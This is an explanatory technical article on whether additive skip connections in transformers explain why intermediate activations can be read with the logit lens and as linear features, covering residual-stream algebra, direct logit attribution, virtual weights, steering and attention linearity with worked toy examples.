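# Do additive skip connections explain why transformer activations can be read with the logit lens and as linear features?

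## How transformer layers add to a shared vector, and what is claimed about it

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes text cut into short units called tokens and returns a probability for every token that might come next. The network holds one vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position, and a stack of layers changes that vector. Interpretability researchers, who study what trained networks compute internally, have found these intermediate vectors surprisingly easy to read. Applying the model's output step to a vector from halfway up the stack often gives a sensible guess at the next word. Many concepts, such as whether a film review is favourable, also correspond to a direction in the space of vectors. A popular explanation for both findings is that each layer adds its output to the vector instead of replacing it.

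### The architecture

The largest version of GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and an embedding matrix $W_E$ gives each token a vector of 1,600 numbers (nostalgebraist, *interpreting GPT*, 2020). GPT-2 also adds a vector that encodes the token's position, while many newer models handle position inside attention instead.

Each layer then contains two blocks, or sublayers. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel, and each head computes how much weight the current position should give to each earlier one, takes a weighted average of vectors derived from those positions, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. The other sublayer, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward block), works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by an input matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear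 function $\sigma$, and multiplies by an output matrix:

$$\text{MLP}(h) = W_{out}\,\sigma(W_{in}\,\text{norm}(h)).$$

What matters here is how the sublayer's result gets back into the vector. An ordinary network would replace $x$ with $f(x)$. A transformer replaces it with $x + f(x)$. Writing $h_\ell$ for the vector after the $\ell$-th sublayer,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad\text{and so}\qquad h_N = h_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{N} f_\ell(h_{\ell-1}).$$

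(This notation omits the dependence of $f_\ell$ on the vectors at earlier positions in an attention sublayer.) A skip connection, or residual connection, is the path that carries $h_{\ell-1}$ past the sublayer unchanged. The running vector $h_\ell$ is the residual stream, and additivity means that sublayers update it by addition. A sublayer "reads" the stream when it multiplies the stream by an input matrix, and "writes" to the stream when it adds its output vector.

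The norm in these formulas is a normalisation step that keeps the numbers in a manageable range. The usual form, layer normalisation, subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. Most language models since GPT-2 are pre-norm, meaning that each sublayer normalises its own copy of the stream and the stream itself is changed only by addition. The sum above is exact only for pre-norm models. In a post-norm model, the normalisation comes after the addition. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a study of a chess-playing network, points out that these repeated normalisations transform the stream directly at every layer, which makes it harder to read with the output step.

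After the last layer, the model normalises the final stream vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which produces one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the exponentials. With no layers, the model would reduce to $W_U W_E$ and could at best guess the next token from the current one alone, for instance "Obama" after "Barack", so any further predictive ability must come from what the sublayers add.

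### Where skip connections came from

Skip connections are older than transformers, and their inventors were trying to make networks trainable. Training sends an error signal backwards through a network, and the signal tends to fade over many steps. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) addressed this in recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. It introduced units through which the error could flow at constant strength, and the resulting network, the LSTM, learned to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps. *Highway Networks* (Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber, 2015) applied the idea to networks with many layers. In each layer, a learned gate $T(x)$ mixes the new output $H(x)$ with the input $x$, giving $H(x)\cdot T(x) + x\cdot(1-T(x))$. In preliminary experiments, networks 900 layers deep could be optimised this way.

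The ungated form $F(x) + x$ comes from the ResNet, an image classifier that He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. They started from the odd result that a 34-layer network without skip connections did worse than an 18-layer one, even on its own training data. On held-out images, the 34-layer network had an error of 28.54%, against 27.94% for the 18-layer one. With skip connections, the deeper network did better, with an error of 25.03% against 27.88%.

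*Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up by the same group, tested changes to the skip path. A 110-layer ResNet had an error of 6.61% on a small image benchmark. Putting a learned linear map on every skip path raised the error to 12.22%, although the network could in principle have learned to leave the path unchanged. Training error also rose, so the paper attributed the worse result to optimisation rather than a lack of expressive power. Removing the skip paths raised the error above 20%, which the paper counted as failure.

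This history matters for testing whether skip connections make networks readable, because a network without them may also learn less and so have fewer concepts to find. Any comparison has to separate the effect on readability from the effect on learning. Interest in how the addition affects a network's internal representations came slightly later. In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed that successive blocks refine an estimate of the same features, whereas the standard view was that each layer computes new ones.

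### The two effects to explain

The logit lens is the simpler of the two to define. Nostalgebraist took stream vectors from the middle of GPT-2 and treated them as if they were the last one:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell)).$$

This is the current definition, though Hugging Face's *J-Space* omits the softmax and gives a list of logits. The original post left out the learned part of the final normalisation. With the softmax, the output is a probability for every token at every depth, which shows how a prediction changes from layer to layer. Given the words "We train GPT-3, an aut", for example, GPT-2's middle layers favour a continuation that would spell "autoreceptor", but the model's final prediction is "autoregressive". How often the lens gives readings this clean varies a good deal between models.

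The logit lens has no parameters of its own, so nobody fits it to the layer it is used on. When it works, the vector at that layer must already be in a form that $W_U$ can decode, although during training the model only unembeds the vector from the last layer. (In GPT-2, $W_U$ is the transpose of the embedding matrix $W_E$, so the model also uses the same weights at the input, but not at the layers in between.) Two later tools translate the vector before unembedding it. As *MicroLens* (2026) summarises them, the tuned lens learns an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) for each layer, and the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, uses the average derivative of the top of the network with respect to the layer. Because of this translation, success with either tool is weaker evidence than success with the logit lens that the layer and the output share a format.

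The second effect is that concepts appear as linear features, meaning directions in the stream. The term covers at least three different findings, and some can hold when others don't.

One claim is about decoding, which researchers test with a linear probe, a small linear model trained to predict some property of the input from the vectors at one layer. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) calls a property $y(x)$ linearly represented at a given layer of a given model if, for some matrix $W$ and constant $b$, the prediction $W h_\ell(x) + b$ has an average error below some tolerance over a stated set of inputs. A probe may have low accuracy only because the researcher chose the wrong property. In a small transformer trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for "black" and "white" pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for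 "mine" and "yours" reached 99% at one of the middle layers.

To steer a model, a researcher picks a vector $v$ for a concept, replaces $h_\ell$ with $h_\ell + \alpha v$ while the model runs, and checks whether the output changes to match the concept. For example, researchers at Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, and its answers shifted towards the topic of the bridge. Lee and colleagues stress that a probe shows only that a linear map can extract information from the activations, and that an intervention such as steering is needed to show that the rest of the network uses that information.

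The last finding is superposition in the everyday sense, meaning that several concepts add up in one vector, so that $h_\ell \approx \sum_i a_i v_i$, with one direction $v_i$ and one strength $a_i$ for each concept present. Successful probes are not enough to show this, because two concepts can each be decodable even when the vector for an input with both is nothing like the sum of their separate contributions. The familiar example comes from the word vectors of recurrent language models in 2013, some years before the transformer, where the difference between "king" and "queen" is close to the difference between "man" and "woman".

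The lens and the probe therefore test different things. A concept is linearly decodable throughout a network if for every layer there is some map $W_\ell$ that reads it. Layers have shared coordinates for that concept if a single map $W$ reads it at every layer. The second condition implies the first, but not the other way round. Nostalgebraist describes a model in which each layer applies an arbitrary rotation to the vector before doing anything else. This model could compute exactly what GPT-2 computes, and no information would be lost. A probe trained on any one layer would do as well as it would without the rotation, since it could absorb the rotation into its own weights, but the logit lens would return nonsense.

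### The claim

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at Anthropic, 2021) is the standard statement of the idea that additivity explains why activations can be read in these ways. It describes the residual stream as having "a deeply linear structure" and observes that the stream does no processing of its own. Sublayers only read from it through a linear map and write to it by adding the output of another, so the paper calls it a communication channel between all layers. Multiplying the output matrix of an early layer by the input matrix of a much later one gives "virtual weights", which measure how strongly the later layer picks up what the earlier one wrote.

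In this picture, the dimensions of the stream act as a kind of memory. An attention head typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions out of hundreds or thousands, so two heads can write to separate subspaces without interfering. What a layer writes stays until another layer removes it. Space is limited because, halfway through a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many MLP neurons as the stream has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues found hints that some neurons and heads clear space by writing the negative of what they read.

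They also say that the stream has no privileged basis. If one rotated it, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave as before. There is therefore no architectural reason to expect dimension 12 to mean anything in particular, although *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) notes that in practice trained models slightly favour the standard axes. The argument concerns a single rotation of the whole stream, so it is compatible both with every layer using the same directions for the same concepts and with the directions changing meaning from layer to layer.

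Elhage and colleagues say that a completely linear stream is very unusual among neural networks, and that even the closely related ResNets lack one. According to them, ResNets apply nonlinear functions either on the stream or whenever a block accesses it. These two cases match the two ResNet designs by He and colleagues. In the 2015 design, a ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, follows each addition, so the stream itself passes through a nonlinearity at every block. The 2016 design moves the ReLU into the branch, where it acts on what the block reads. The stream is then an exact sum of everything before it, apart from a few points where the network changes the vector's size.

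That second ResNet design is close to a transformer, since both have a purely additive stream and apply a nonlinear operation when a layer reads from it. The ResNet cuts off negative values one coordinate at a time, while the transformer normalises the vector. Elhage and colleagues argue that normalisation is nearly harmless. Subtracting the mean is linear, and the learned scale and shift can merge into the neighbouring matrices. That leaves only division by the standard deviation, which rescales the whole vector by one number without changing its direction. The argument is sound, but that number depends on everything else in the stream, so a read is linear only up to a factor that varies from input to input. The transformers they analysed in detail were also toy models, with at most two layers and no MLPs.

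Put together from Elhage and colleagues and from the writers who built on them, the full argument runs as follows.

1. The stream at any depth is the sum of the token embedding and the outputs of all earlier sublayers.
2. Sublayers read the stream through a matrix and write to it by adding a vector.
3. Therefore the layers share coordinates: a direction that stands for a concept at one depth stands for the same concept at other depths.
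4. Therefore the final unembedding can decode intermediate vectors, and the logit lens works.
5. Therefore concepts take the form of directions that a probe can find and an added vector can change.

Premise 1 is simple algebra for a pre-norm model, but it does not imply that the contributions build up in an orderly way. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025) found that in five of seven major open models, adjacent layers systematically counteract each other's additions. Premise 1 still holds in those models, because the terms of a sum can be large and cancel. Premise 2 is true of the first and last operation in each sublayer, with the reservation about normalisation. It does not cover the operations in between, which include the MLP's nonlinear function and the computation of attention weights.

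Steps 3 to 5 are disputed. Elhage and colleagues' account of the channel suggests step 3 without quite asserting it, since layers could hardly communicate if later ones couldn't locate what earlier ones wrote. But a later layer can learn to read whatever format an earlier one uses, and two layers that never exchange information need not use the same format.

Others have made the inference more openly. On the forum LessWrong, Chris Krapu asked why a given dimension should be associated with "dog" in layer after layer, as the logit lens seems to require. Nostalgebraist answered only that the model has residual connections. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* likewise describes the lens as resting on a shared basis that residual connections make possible, and *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes it as exploiting the residual structure. Nostalgebraist's original post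 was more careful. It argued that addition makes it easy for a layer to leave the vector unchanged, which "tends to" keep the basis the same unless there is some reason to switch, and that a common training penalty on large weights encourages small, gradual changes. This argument is about what training is likely to find, so it allows for exceptions.

Step 5 may not need steps 3 and 4. If every sublayer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix, then the next sublayer can easily detect a concept that lies along a direction, and training may favour such concepts for that reason alone. An ordinary network with no skip connections also begins each layer with a matrix multiplication, so premise 2 could support step 5 without any contribution from additivity.

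The computer scientist John Hewitt reports often hearing that the linearity of the residual stream justifies the logit lens and steering. He rejects this inference altogether in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, arguing that a sum of nonlinear functions guarantees nothing useful about either. Yet he thinks residual connections very likely make it easier to learn functions for which additive interventions work. These positions are consistent because "additivity explains readability" can mean several things.

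The claim that additive skip connections explain these effects can mean three things. The first is that additivity is sufficient, so that any network with the update $x + f(x)$ will have shared coordinates, or linear features, however it is trained. One additive network that the logit lens cannot read would refute this for shared coordinates. The second is that additivity is necessary, which a single network that shows the effect without skip connections would refute. The third is that additivity helps, by making readable solutions more common or more pronounced among the networks that training produces. No single example can test this, so it requires comparing networks that differ in their skip connections but are otherwise as similar as possible, including in how well they have learned their task. The answer may also differ between the two effects, since a network can lose its shared coordinates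 and keep all its linear features.

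## What the sum guarantees and what it does not

The first premise, that the stream is the sum of everything written to it, has an exact consequence for the logits. Let $f_\ell$ stand for the vector that sublayer $\ell$ added on one particular input, so that the final stream vector is $h_N = h_0 + f_1 + \dots + f_N$. Apart from its division by the standard deviation $\rho$, the final normalisation can merge into the unembedding. If $u_t$ is the resulting vector for token $t$, and $b_t$ a constant, the token's logit is

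$$z_t = \frac{u_t\cdot h_0}{\rho} + \sum_{\ell=1}^{N}\frac{u_t\cdot f_\ell}{\rho} + b_t.$$

With $\rho$ fixed at the value the model computed for that input, the logit splits exactly into one term for the embedding and one for each sublayer. Researchers call this direct logit attribution. In *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2023) built on this split to trace which earlier words made GPT-2 prefer "has" to "have". Each sublayer's term can be split further, because an attention sublayer's output is a sum over its heads and an MLP's is a sum over its neurons.

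### A worked example

A toy model has a stream of two numbers, $x$ and $y$, and a vocabulary of two tokens, "cat" with $u = (2, 1)$ and "dog" with $u = (1, 2)$. The final normalisation divides by the vector's length, and the sublayers read the stream without normalising it. The embedding is $(1, 0)$. Sublayer 1 always adds $(1, 1)$. Sublayers 2 and 3 are MLPs with one neuron each. The neuron in sublayer 2 has activation $\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ and adds that activation times $(0, 2)$. The neuron in sublayer 3 has activation $\text{ReLU}(y - 2)$ and adds that activation times $(1, 1)$.

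The stream then goes from $(1, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$, $(2, 3)$ and finally $(3, 4)$, which has length 5. Dividing each contribution by 5 gives the following split.

| Added by | Vector | Part of "cat" logit | Part of "dog" logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Sublayer 1 | (1, 1) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Sublayer 2 | (0, 2) | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Sublayer 3 | (1, 1) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Total | (3, 4) | 2.0 | 2.2 |

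The model predicts "dog", and sublayer 2 is the only one whose write favours it. But the table does not show what would happen without that write. If sublayer 2 added nothing, sublayer 3 would receive $(2, 1)$ and its neuron would not fire, so the third write would also be zero. Even with the divisor held at 5, the logit for "cat" would fall by 1.0, rather than the 0.4 implied by the table. The divisor would actually shrink too, because the final vector would be shorter, and this would raise both logits.

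Both complications occur in real models. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a 12-layer model with the architecture of the smallest GPT-2 and removed the neurons and attention channels with the largest terms for the predicted token. Whether Oskin removed 4, 16 or 64 of them, the token's logit fell by only 42–50% of the sum of their terms, because the remaining components computed something different after the removal. In the released GPT-2, the shrinking divisor gave the measured effect the opposite sign to the predicted one. Oskin therefore prefers to measure the gap between the top token's logit and the next highest, which does not change when all logits shift by the same amount.

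The terms also largely cancel. In the same 12-layer model, the contributions against the predicted token were typically 20 times as large as the net total. Just 53 of the model's 46,080 components were enough to reach 90% of the net total when contributions were counted with their signs, but it took 23,971 to reach 90% of the total absolute size. The identity is exact under either convention, so we can't use it to determine how many components a prediction depends on.

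A single term can be misleading even when nobody removes anything. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a four-layer transformer in which one first-layer head writes a vector and six of the eight third-layer heads write in the opposite direction, together removing about 91% of it. When a prompt about a cupboard ended "either on the top or on the", the model correctly predicted "bottom", and the first-layer head had a large term in favour of that word. Its term stayed the same when the researchers fed the head text unrelated to cupboards, so it could not have been using the prompt to choose the word. The terms of the six third-layer heads cancel much of this apparent contribution, and the full sum is still correct, but a researcher who looked only at the first-layer head would wrongly conclude that it had used the prompt to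 predict "bottom".

Direct logit attribution remains useful for deciding which components to test. In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) used it to rank attention heads by how much they add to the correct answer when they read the relevant passage of a long text. Disabling the top 50 heads in Qwen3-8B cut its score on a retrieval test from 0.401 to 0.000, while disabling 50 heads chosen by an older method, based on where heads attend, left it at 0.292. The ranking was a much weaker guide to individual heads, with only two of its top ten also in the top ten of a causal test that intervened on each head. Gema and colleagues also note that the method assumes a direct path from each head to the output, an assumption that is more accurate for late layers.

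### Virtual weights

The same algebra applies when the reader is another sublayer and not the unembedding. Suppose an early MLP has activations $a$ and adds $W_{out}\,a$ to the stream. Apart from the scaling in the normalisation, this write contributes

$$(W_{in}W_{out})\,a$$

to the input of the neurons in a later MLP. The product in brackets is the matrix of virtual weights that Elhage and colleagues describe, and one can compute it without running the model. In the toy example, the neuron in sublayer 2 writes along $(0, 2)$ and the neuron in sublayer 3 reads along $(0, 1)$, so the virtual weight between them is 2.

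These connections can carry signals that a later neuron picks up when an earlier layer places them along its input weights, at least across two layers. Oskin chose a neuron in layer 10 that promotes the word "around" and, at layer 8, added a vector pointing along that neuron's input weights, adjusted for the normalisation. The word rose from 1,116th to 32nd place among the model's predictions. Disabling the neuron removed about 90% of the improvement, and the average over twelve such neurons was 86%. Directions estimated from the neurons' activations worked less well, with 55% of the effect passing through the chosen neuron.

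A virtual weight does not show whether the connection is ever used. Two neurons may have a strong virtual weight between them but never be active on the same text. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which studies parts of weight matrices rather than neurons, therefore multiplies the overlap between a write direction and a read direction by a measure of how much the two components are active together. Some overlaps may also serve no purpose. If a model stores more concepts than its stream has dimensions, their directions cannot all be perpendicular, so some writers will overlap with some readers by accident. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) tested this in a toy model built to contain such "interference weights". Keeping only the most important virtual weights and setting the rest to zero gave a lower error than leaving the model intact.

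Virtual weights also describe only the direct connection between two layers. What the earlier layer writes may change what the layers in between add, and the later layer reads those changes too. An ordinary derivative of the later activation with respect to the earlier one combines the direct and indirect effects, so *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) blocks some of the routes in the calculation to isolate the direct part. Each layer also divides its input by that input's standard deviation. Elhage and colleagues treat this as a variable weight on each path and warn that it makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare.

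### Hewitt's objection

Direct logit attribution and virtual weights both treat the writes to the residual stream as fixed, but steering changes the stream partway through, which changes the later writes. This is the core of John Hewitt's argument in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*.

Hewitt accepts that the residual stream is a sum. If the outputs of all sublayers are the columns of a matrix $\mathcal{H}$, then the stream, leaving aside the embedding, is $\mathcal{H}\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. This is linear in the sublayer outputs. That linearity would justify steering only if adding a vector $v$ to the stream after sublayer $q$ changed the later stream to $\mathcal{H}\mathbf{1} + v$, or at least to $\mathcal{H}\mathbf{1} + g(v)$ for some simple function $g$. But every sublayer after $q$ receives a different input, so every later column of $\mathcal{H}$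 changes. The change is nonlinear, mainly because of the MLPs' activation function and the normalisation, and also because attention draws on other positions.

The toy model shows how much the later sublayers' responses can matter. Suppose we add $v = (1, 0)$ after sublayer 1. On its own, $v$ favours "cat", and if the later writes stayed the same, the final vector would be $(4, 4)$ and the two tokens would tie. But sublayer 2 now receives $(3, 1)$ and adds $(0, 4)$, and sublayer 3 receives $(3, 5)$ and adds $(3, 3)$. The final vector is $(6, 8)$, exactly double the original $(3, 4)$, so after normalisation both logits are the same as before. Subtracting $v$ stops both neurons from firing and gives $(1, 1)$, which is a tie, even though $-v$ on its own favours "dog". Adding $v$ changes the final vector by $(3, 4)$, while subtracting it changes the vector by $(-2, -3)$. If the response were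 linear, these changes would be exact opposites.

Hewitt adds that activations are sums in this sense even in a network without skip connections. There, the vector after layer $\ell$ is a weighted sum of all layer outputs so far, with a weight of one for the latest output and zero for the others. If linearity in the layer outputs were enough to make activations readable, the activations of any network would be readable.

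That rules out "the stream is linear" as an explanation, but the weights still matter. If the last layer has a weight of one and all earlier layers have a weight of zero, direct logit attribution assigns the whole logit to the last layer and gives no information about the others. If every weight is one, the final vector includes each earlier write in its original form, together with whatever later layers add.

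A smaller part of the argument does not hold for pre-norm models. Hewitt writes the MLP as $\text{Norm}(W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x))$, with the normalisation after the output matrix, and infers that its contribution is not linear even in the activations of its own neurons. The standard pre-norm design, which Oskin uses and Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) also describe in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, normalises the input instead and applies nothing after the output matrix. Each neuron therefore adds a fixed vector multiplied by its activation. Hewitt's formula would suit a model that normalises each sublayer's output before adding it. In pre-norm models, the MLP's output can be split into contributions from individual neurons, but the main objection still holds because the activations depend nonlinearly on the stream.

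### The direct path to the output

Additivity does secure something for an added vector, and derivatives show what. Let $F'_\ell$ be the Jacobian of sublayer $\ell$, the matrix that gives the change in its output for a small change in its input. With a skip connection, a small change to the stream passes through the sublayer as $I + F'_\ell$, where the identity matrix $I$ stands for the unchanged copy. From sublayer $q$ to the end, the chain rule gives

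$$\frac{\partial h_N}{\partial h_q} = (I + F'_N)\cdots(I + F'_{q+1}) = I + \sum_{\ell} F'_\ell + \sum_{\ell < m} F'_m F'_\ell + \dots$$

where the sums run over the sublayers after $q$. Each term is one route through the network, passing through some sublayers and skipping the others. For 12 layers, or 24 sublayers, there are about 16.8 million routes, and exactly one of them skips everything. Without skip connections, the derivative is the single product $F'_N\cdots F'_{q+1}$, with no identity term. (Averaging the derivative over many inputs gives the matrix that the Jacobian lens uses.)

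In the toy model, the identity term carries $v = (1, 0)$ to the end unchanged. The route through sublayer 2 alone adds $(0, 2)$, the route through sublayer 3 alone adds nothing, and the route through both adds $(2, 2)$. The total is $(3, 4)$, the change found above. The match is exact because both neurons stay active when $v$ is added. With the same Jacobians but no skip connections, only the route through both sublayers would exist, and the change would be $(2, 2)$.

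He and colleagues derived the identity term for ResNets to explain why they train well. They argue that the training signal is unlikely to vanish, because the correction terms would have to cancel the identity on every example in a batch. Their analysis also shows that the direct path is fragile. If each skip connection multiplies the stream by some $\lambda$, the identity term after $n$ blocks becomes $\lambda^n I$. Halving the stream at each of the 54 blocks in their 110-layer network would shrink the term to about $6 \times 10^{-17}$. When they halved both the skip path and the block's output, the error nearly doubled, to 12.35%.

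The derivative holds only for small changes, but a similar statement is exact for a vector of any size:

$$h'_N - h_N = v + \sum_{\ell > q}\big[f_\ell(h'_{\ell-1}) - f_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big],$$

where $h'$ is the stream after adding $v$. So $v$ persists in its original coordinates unless something cancels it. This condition is a weak one in principle. If a sublayer learned $f(x) = g(x) - x$, then $x + f(x)$ would equal $g(x)$, and the layer would replace the stream just as a layer without a skip connection does. Nothing in the addition itself rules this out. The erasing heads in Janiak and colleagues' model are a partial case, and they respond to what they find in the stream. When the researchers prevented those heads from reading the early head's output, 91% of it was still there after their layer, compared with 12% normally.

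Pre-norm models limit cancellation because each sublayer reads a normalised copy of the stream. However long $v$ is, each sublayer's input is bounded, and so is the output it adds. Taimeskhanov and colleagues use this to prove that adding $\alpha v$ at every position makes it dominate the final stream as $\alpha$ grows. Whatever the prompt, the logits then approach $W_U\,\text{norm}(v)$, which is the logit lens applied to $v$.

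This guarantee depends on the skip connections, but it doesn't ensure that the tokens in the limit will be related to the concept. In the experiments they often were. At $\alpha = 200$, the most likely tokens for a "joy" vector included "happiness" and "ecstatic", and vectors from middle and late layers gave tokens closer to the concept than vectors from early ones. A model at that strength is of little use, since its output hardly depends on the text it was given.

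At ordinary strengths, the response of the later layers can be much larger than the vector that caused it. Oskin added vectors a tenth as long as the typical stream vector before layer 3 of the 12-layer model and compared the resulting change with the original direction. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was 0.89 after one layer and 0.25 after nine. The cosine could fall this low with all of $v$ still present if the response were perpendicular to $v$ and nearly four times as long. Random vectors, which no part of the model had learned to read, kept their direction best. Oskin also found that a rotation of $v$ accounted for only a small part of the change, and none of the fitted maps could predict the direction of the rest.

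Two studies of steering vectors also show that later layers alter the effect of an added vector. In *One Model, Many Minds* (2026), the angle between the steered and unsteered stream grew from about 12° at the layer where the vector was added to more than 40° at the last layer, so the later layers amplified the disturbance. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) compared the shifts that a steering vector produced. If the later stream gained a fixed function of $v$, as in the equation Hewitt rejects, those shifts would all be the same. At the next layer they nearly were, with cosine similarities of at least 0.8. The similarity then declined through the middle of the network and rose again towards the end, never falling below 0.3. The effect of an added vector is far more regular than Hewitt's algebra requires. Additivity accounts for the part of the change that is $v$ itself, and the regularity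 of the rest depends on what the later sublayers have learned.

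## Attention's linearity in its values and how features are coded

Hewitt's objection is strongest for MLPs, which pass everything they read through a nonlinear function. An attention head's output, by contrast, is a linear function of the vectors it reads when the attention weights are held fixed. This linearity is a reason, separate from the skip connections, to expect concepts to be represented as directions.

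### The output of an attention head

Let $x_j$ be the vector that a head reads at position $j$, which in a pre-norm model is a normalised copy of the stream. The head multiplies each $x_j$ by a matrix $W_V$ to get a shorter "value" vector. For its output at position $i$, it averages the value vectors with weights $A_{ij}$, which are never negative and add up to 1, and multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$. Since that last step is also a matrix multiplication, $W_O$ can move inside the sum:

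$$o_i = W_O\sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,W_V x_j = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\,W_O W_V\,x_j.$$

Elhage and colleagues treat the product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ as a single matrix. They point out that the attention pattern $A$ determines which positions a head reads from, while $W_{OV}$ separately determines what information it reads and how it writes that information to the destination. If $x_j$ contains a concept along the direction $v$ with strength $a$, then for a fixed pattern the concept adds $a\,A_{ij}\,W_{OV}v$ to the destination, whatever else the source vectors contain.

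The output is no longer linear once the pattern can change, because the weights depend on the same vectors:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k\le i} e^{s_{ik}}},\qquad s_{ij} = x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,x_j,$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are two more learned matrices. (Models also divide the scores $s_{ij}$ by a constant.) Suppose a head reads two tokens with equal scores and so gives each a weight of 0.5. Adding a vector that raises the first token's score by 2 changes the weights to 0.88 and 0.12. The destination then receives more of everything in the first token and less of everything in the second, as well as the added vector.

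Normalisation is the other obstacle. Once its linear parts are merged into the weight matrices, it gives $x_j = h_j/\rho_j$, where $h_j$ is the stream vector at position $j$ and $\rho_j$ is its standard deviation. The coefficient on $h_j$ is therefore $A_{ij}/\rho_j$, and $\rho_j$ changes with $h_j$. In *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, Hewitt accepts that attention combines linearly mapped vectors linearly, but argues that this division stops the output from being linear in the stream. That is strictly correct, so it matters how much the changing attention weights and the division affect what real models do.

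### Holding the pattern fixed

One way to make a transformer linear is to freeze its nonlinear parts at the values they have on a particular prompt. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) did this for whole models, treating the attention weights, normalisation divisors and MLP gates as constants. On the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", the resulting linear map reproduced each model's output vector with a relative error of about one in a million, or one in a thousand at lower numerical precision. This close match is expected from the algebra, because the frozen constants come from the prompt itself. A different prompt needs a different map.

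Freezing is more informative when researchers use it to trace where a prediction came from. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced the MLPs of two models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku, with substitutes built from features that are mostly inactive and often have a recognisable meaning. It then froze the attention patterns and the divisors, which makes the input to any feature an exact sum of contributions from earlier features. Each contribution is a sum over routes, where a step along a skip connection leaves the vector unchanged and a step through a head multiplies it by $A_{ij}W_{OV}$.

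This works well when the interesting part of the computation is the information that heads move between positions. For example, given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The traced routes connect the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features at the last position that promote their first letters. The heads write into a subspace at that position, and MLPs amplify what the heads wrote.

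In other cases the trace is nearly useless. If a text mentions Aunt Sally and later repeats the word "Aunt", the model predicts "Sally", and the trace shows only that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally". The head attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it, but this step is in the frozen attention pattern, so the trace doesn't explain it. On a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the trace shows that the letter B came from option B, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right answer.

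Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well their substitute predicts the effect of a disturbance. One layer after the disturbance, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4, and the errors grew over later layers. These figures don't measure the error caused by freezing the attention patterns, because the team froze them in the original model too. They suspect that the missing normalisation made the predicted sizes less accurate than the predicted directions.

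*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. They computed the Jacobian lens for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with and without the part of the derivative that passes through changes in the attention pattern. Both versions were about equally good at finding the intermediate concepts that a prompt required. Removing the lens's directions from the residual stream could change the output more when the lens was computed without that part. So most of what this lens picks up travels through the values. But the lens averages over a thousand prompts, so shifts in attention that matter on one prompt could cancel out.

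Even the attention pattern has some linear structure before the exponential. The score $s_{ij}$ is linear in $x_j$ when $x_i$ is fixed, and linear in $x_i$ when $x_j$ is fixed, so it splits into a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) uses interactions between features to explain attention patterns, and adds this missing explanation to the traces.

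### Removing normalisation from GPT-2

Freezing a divisor at its value for one prompt leaves the model's behaviour on that prompt unchanged. Replacing it with a single constant for all prompts is a much harder test, because the model can then no longer rescale each token's vector individually. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, tried this on the smallest GPT-2. Making all the replacements at once broke the model. Its loss, the average negative log probability it gives to the correct next token, became undefined or stayed far above 20, whereas assigning equal probability to every token would give a loss of 10.8.

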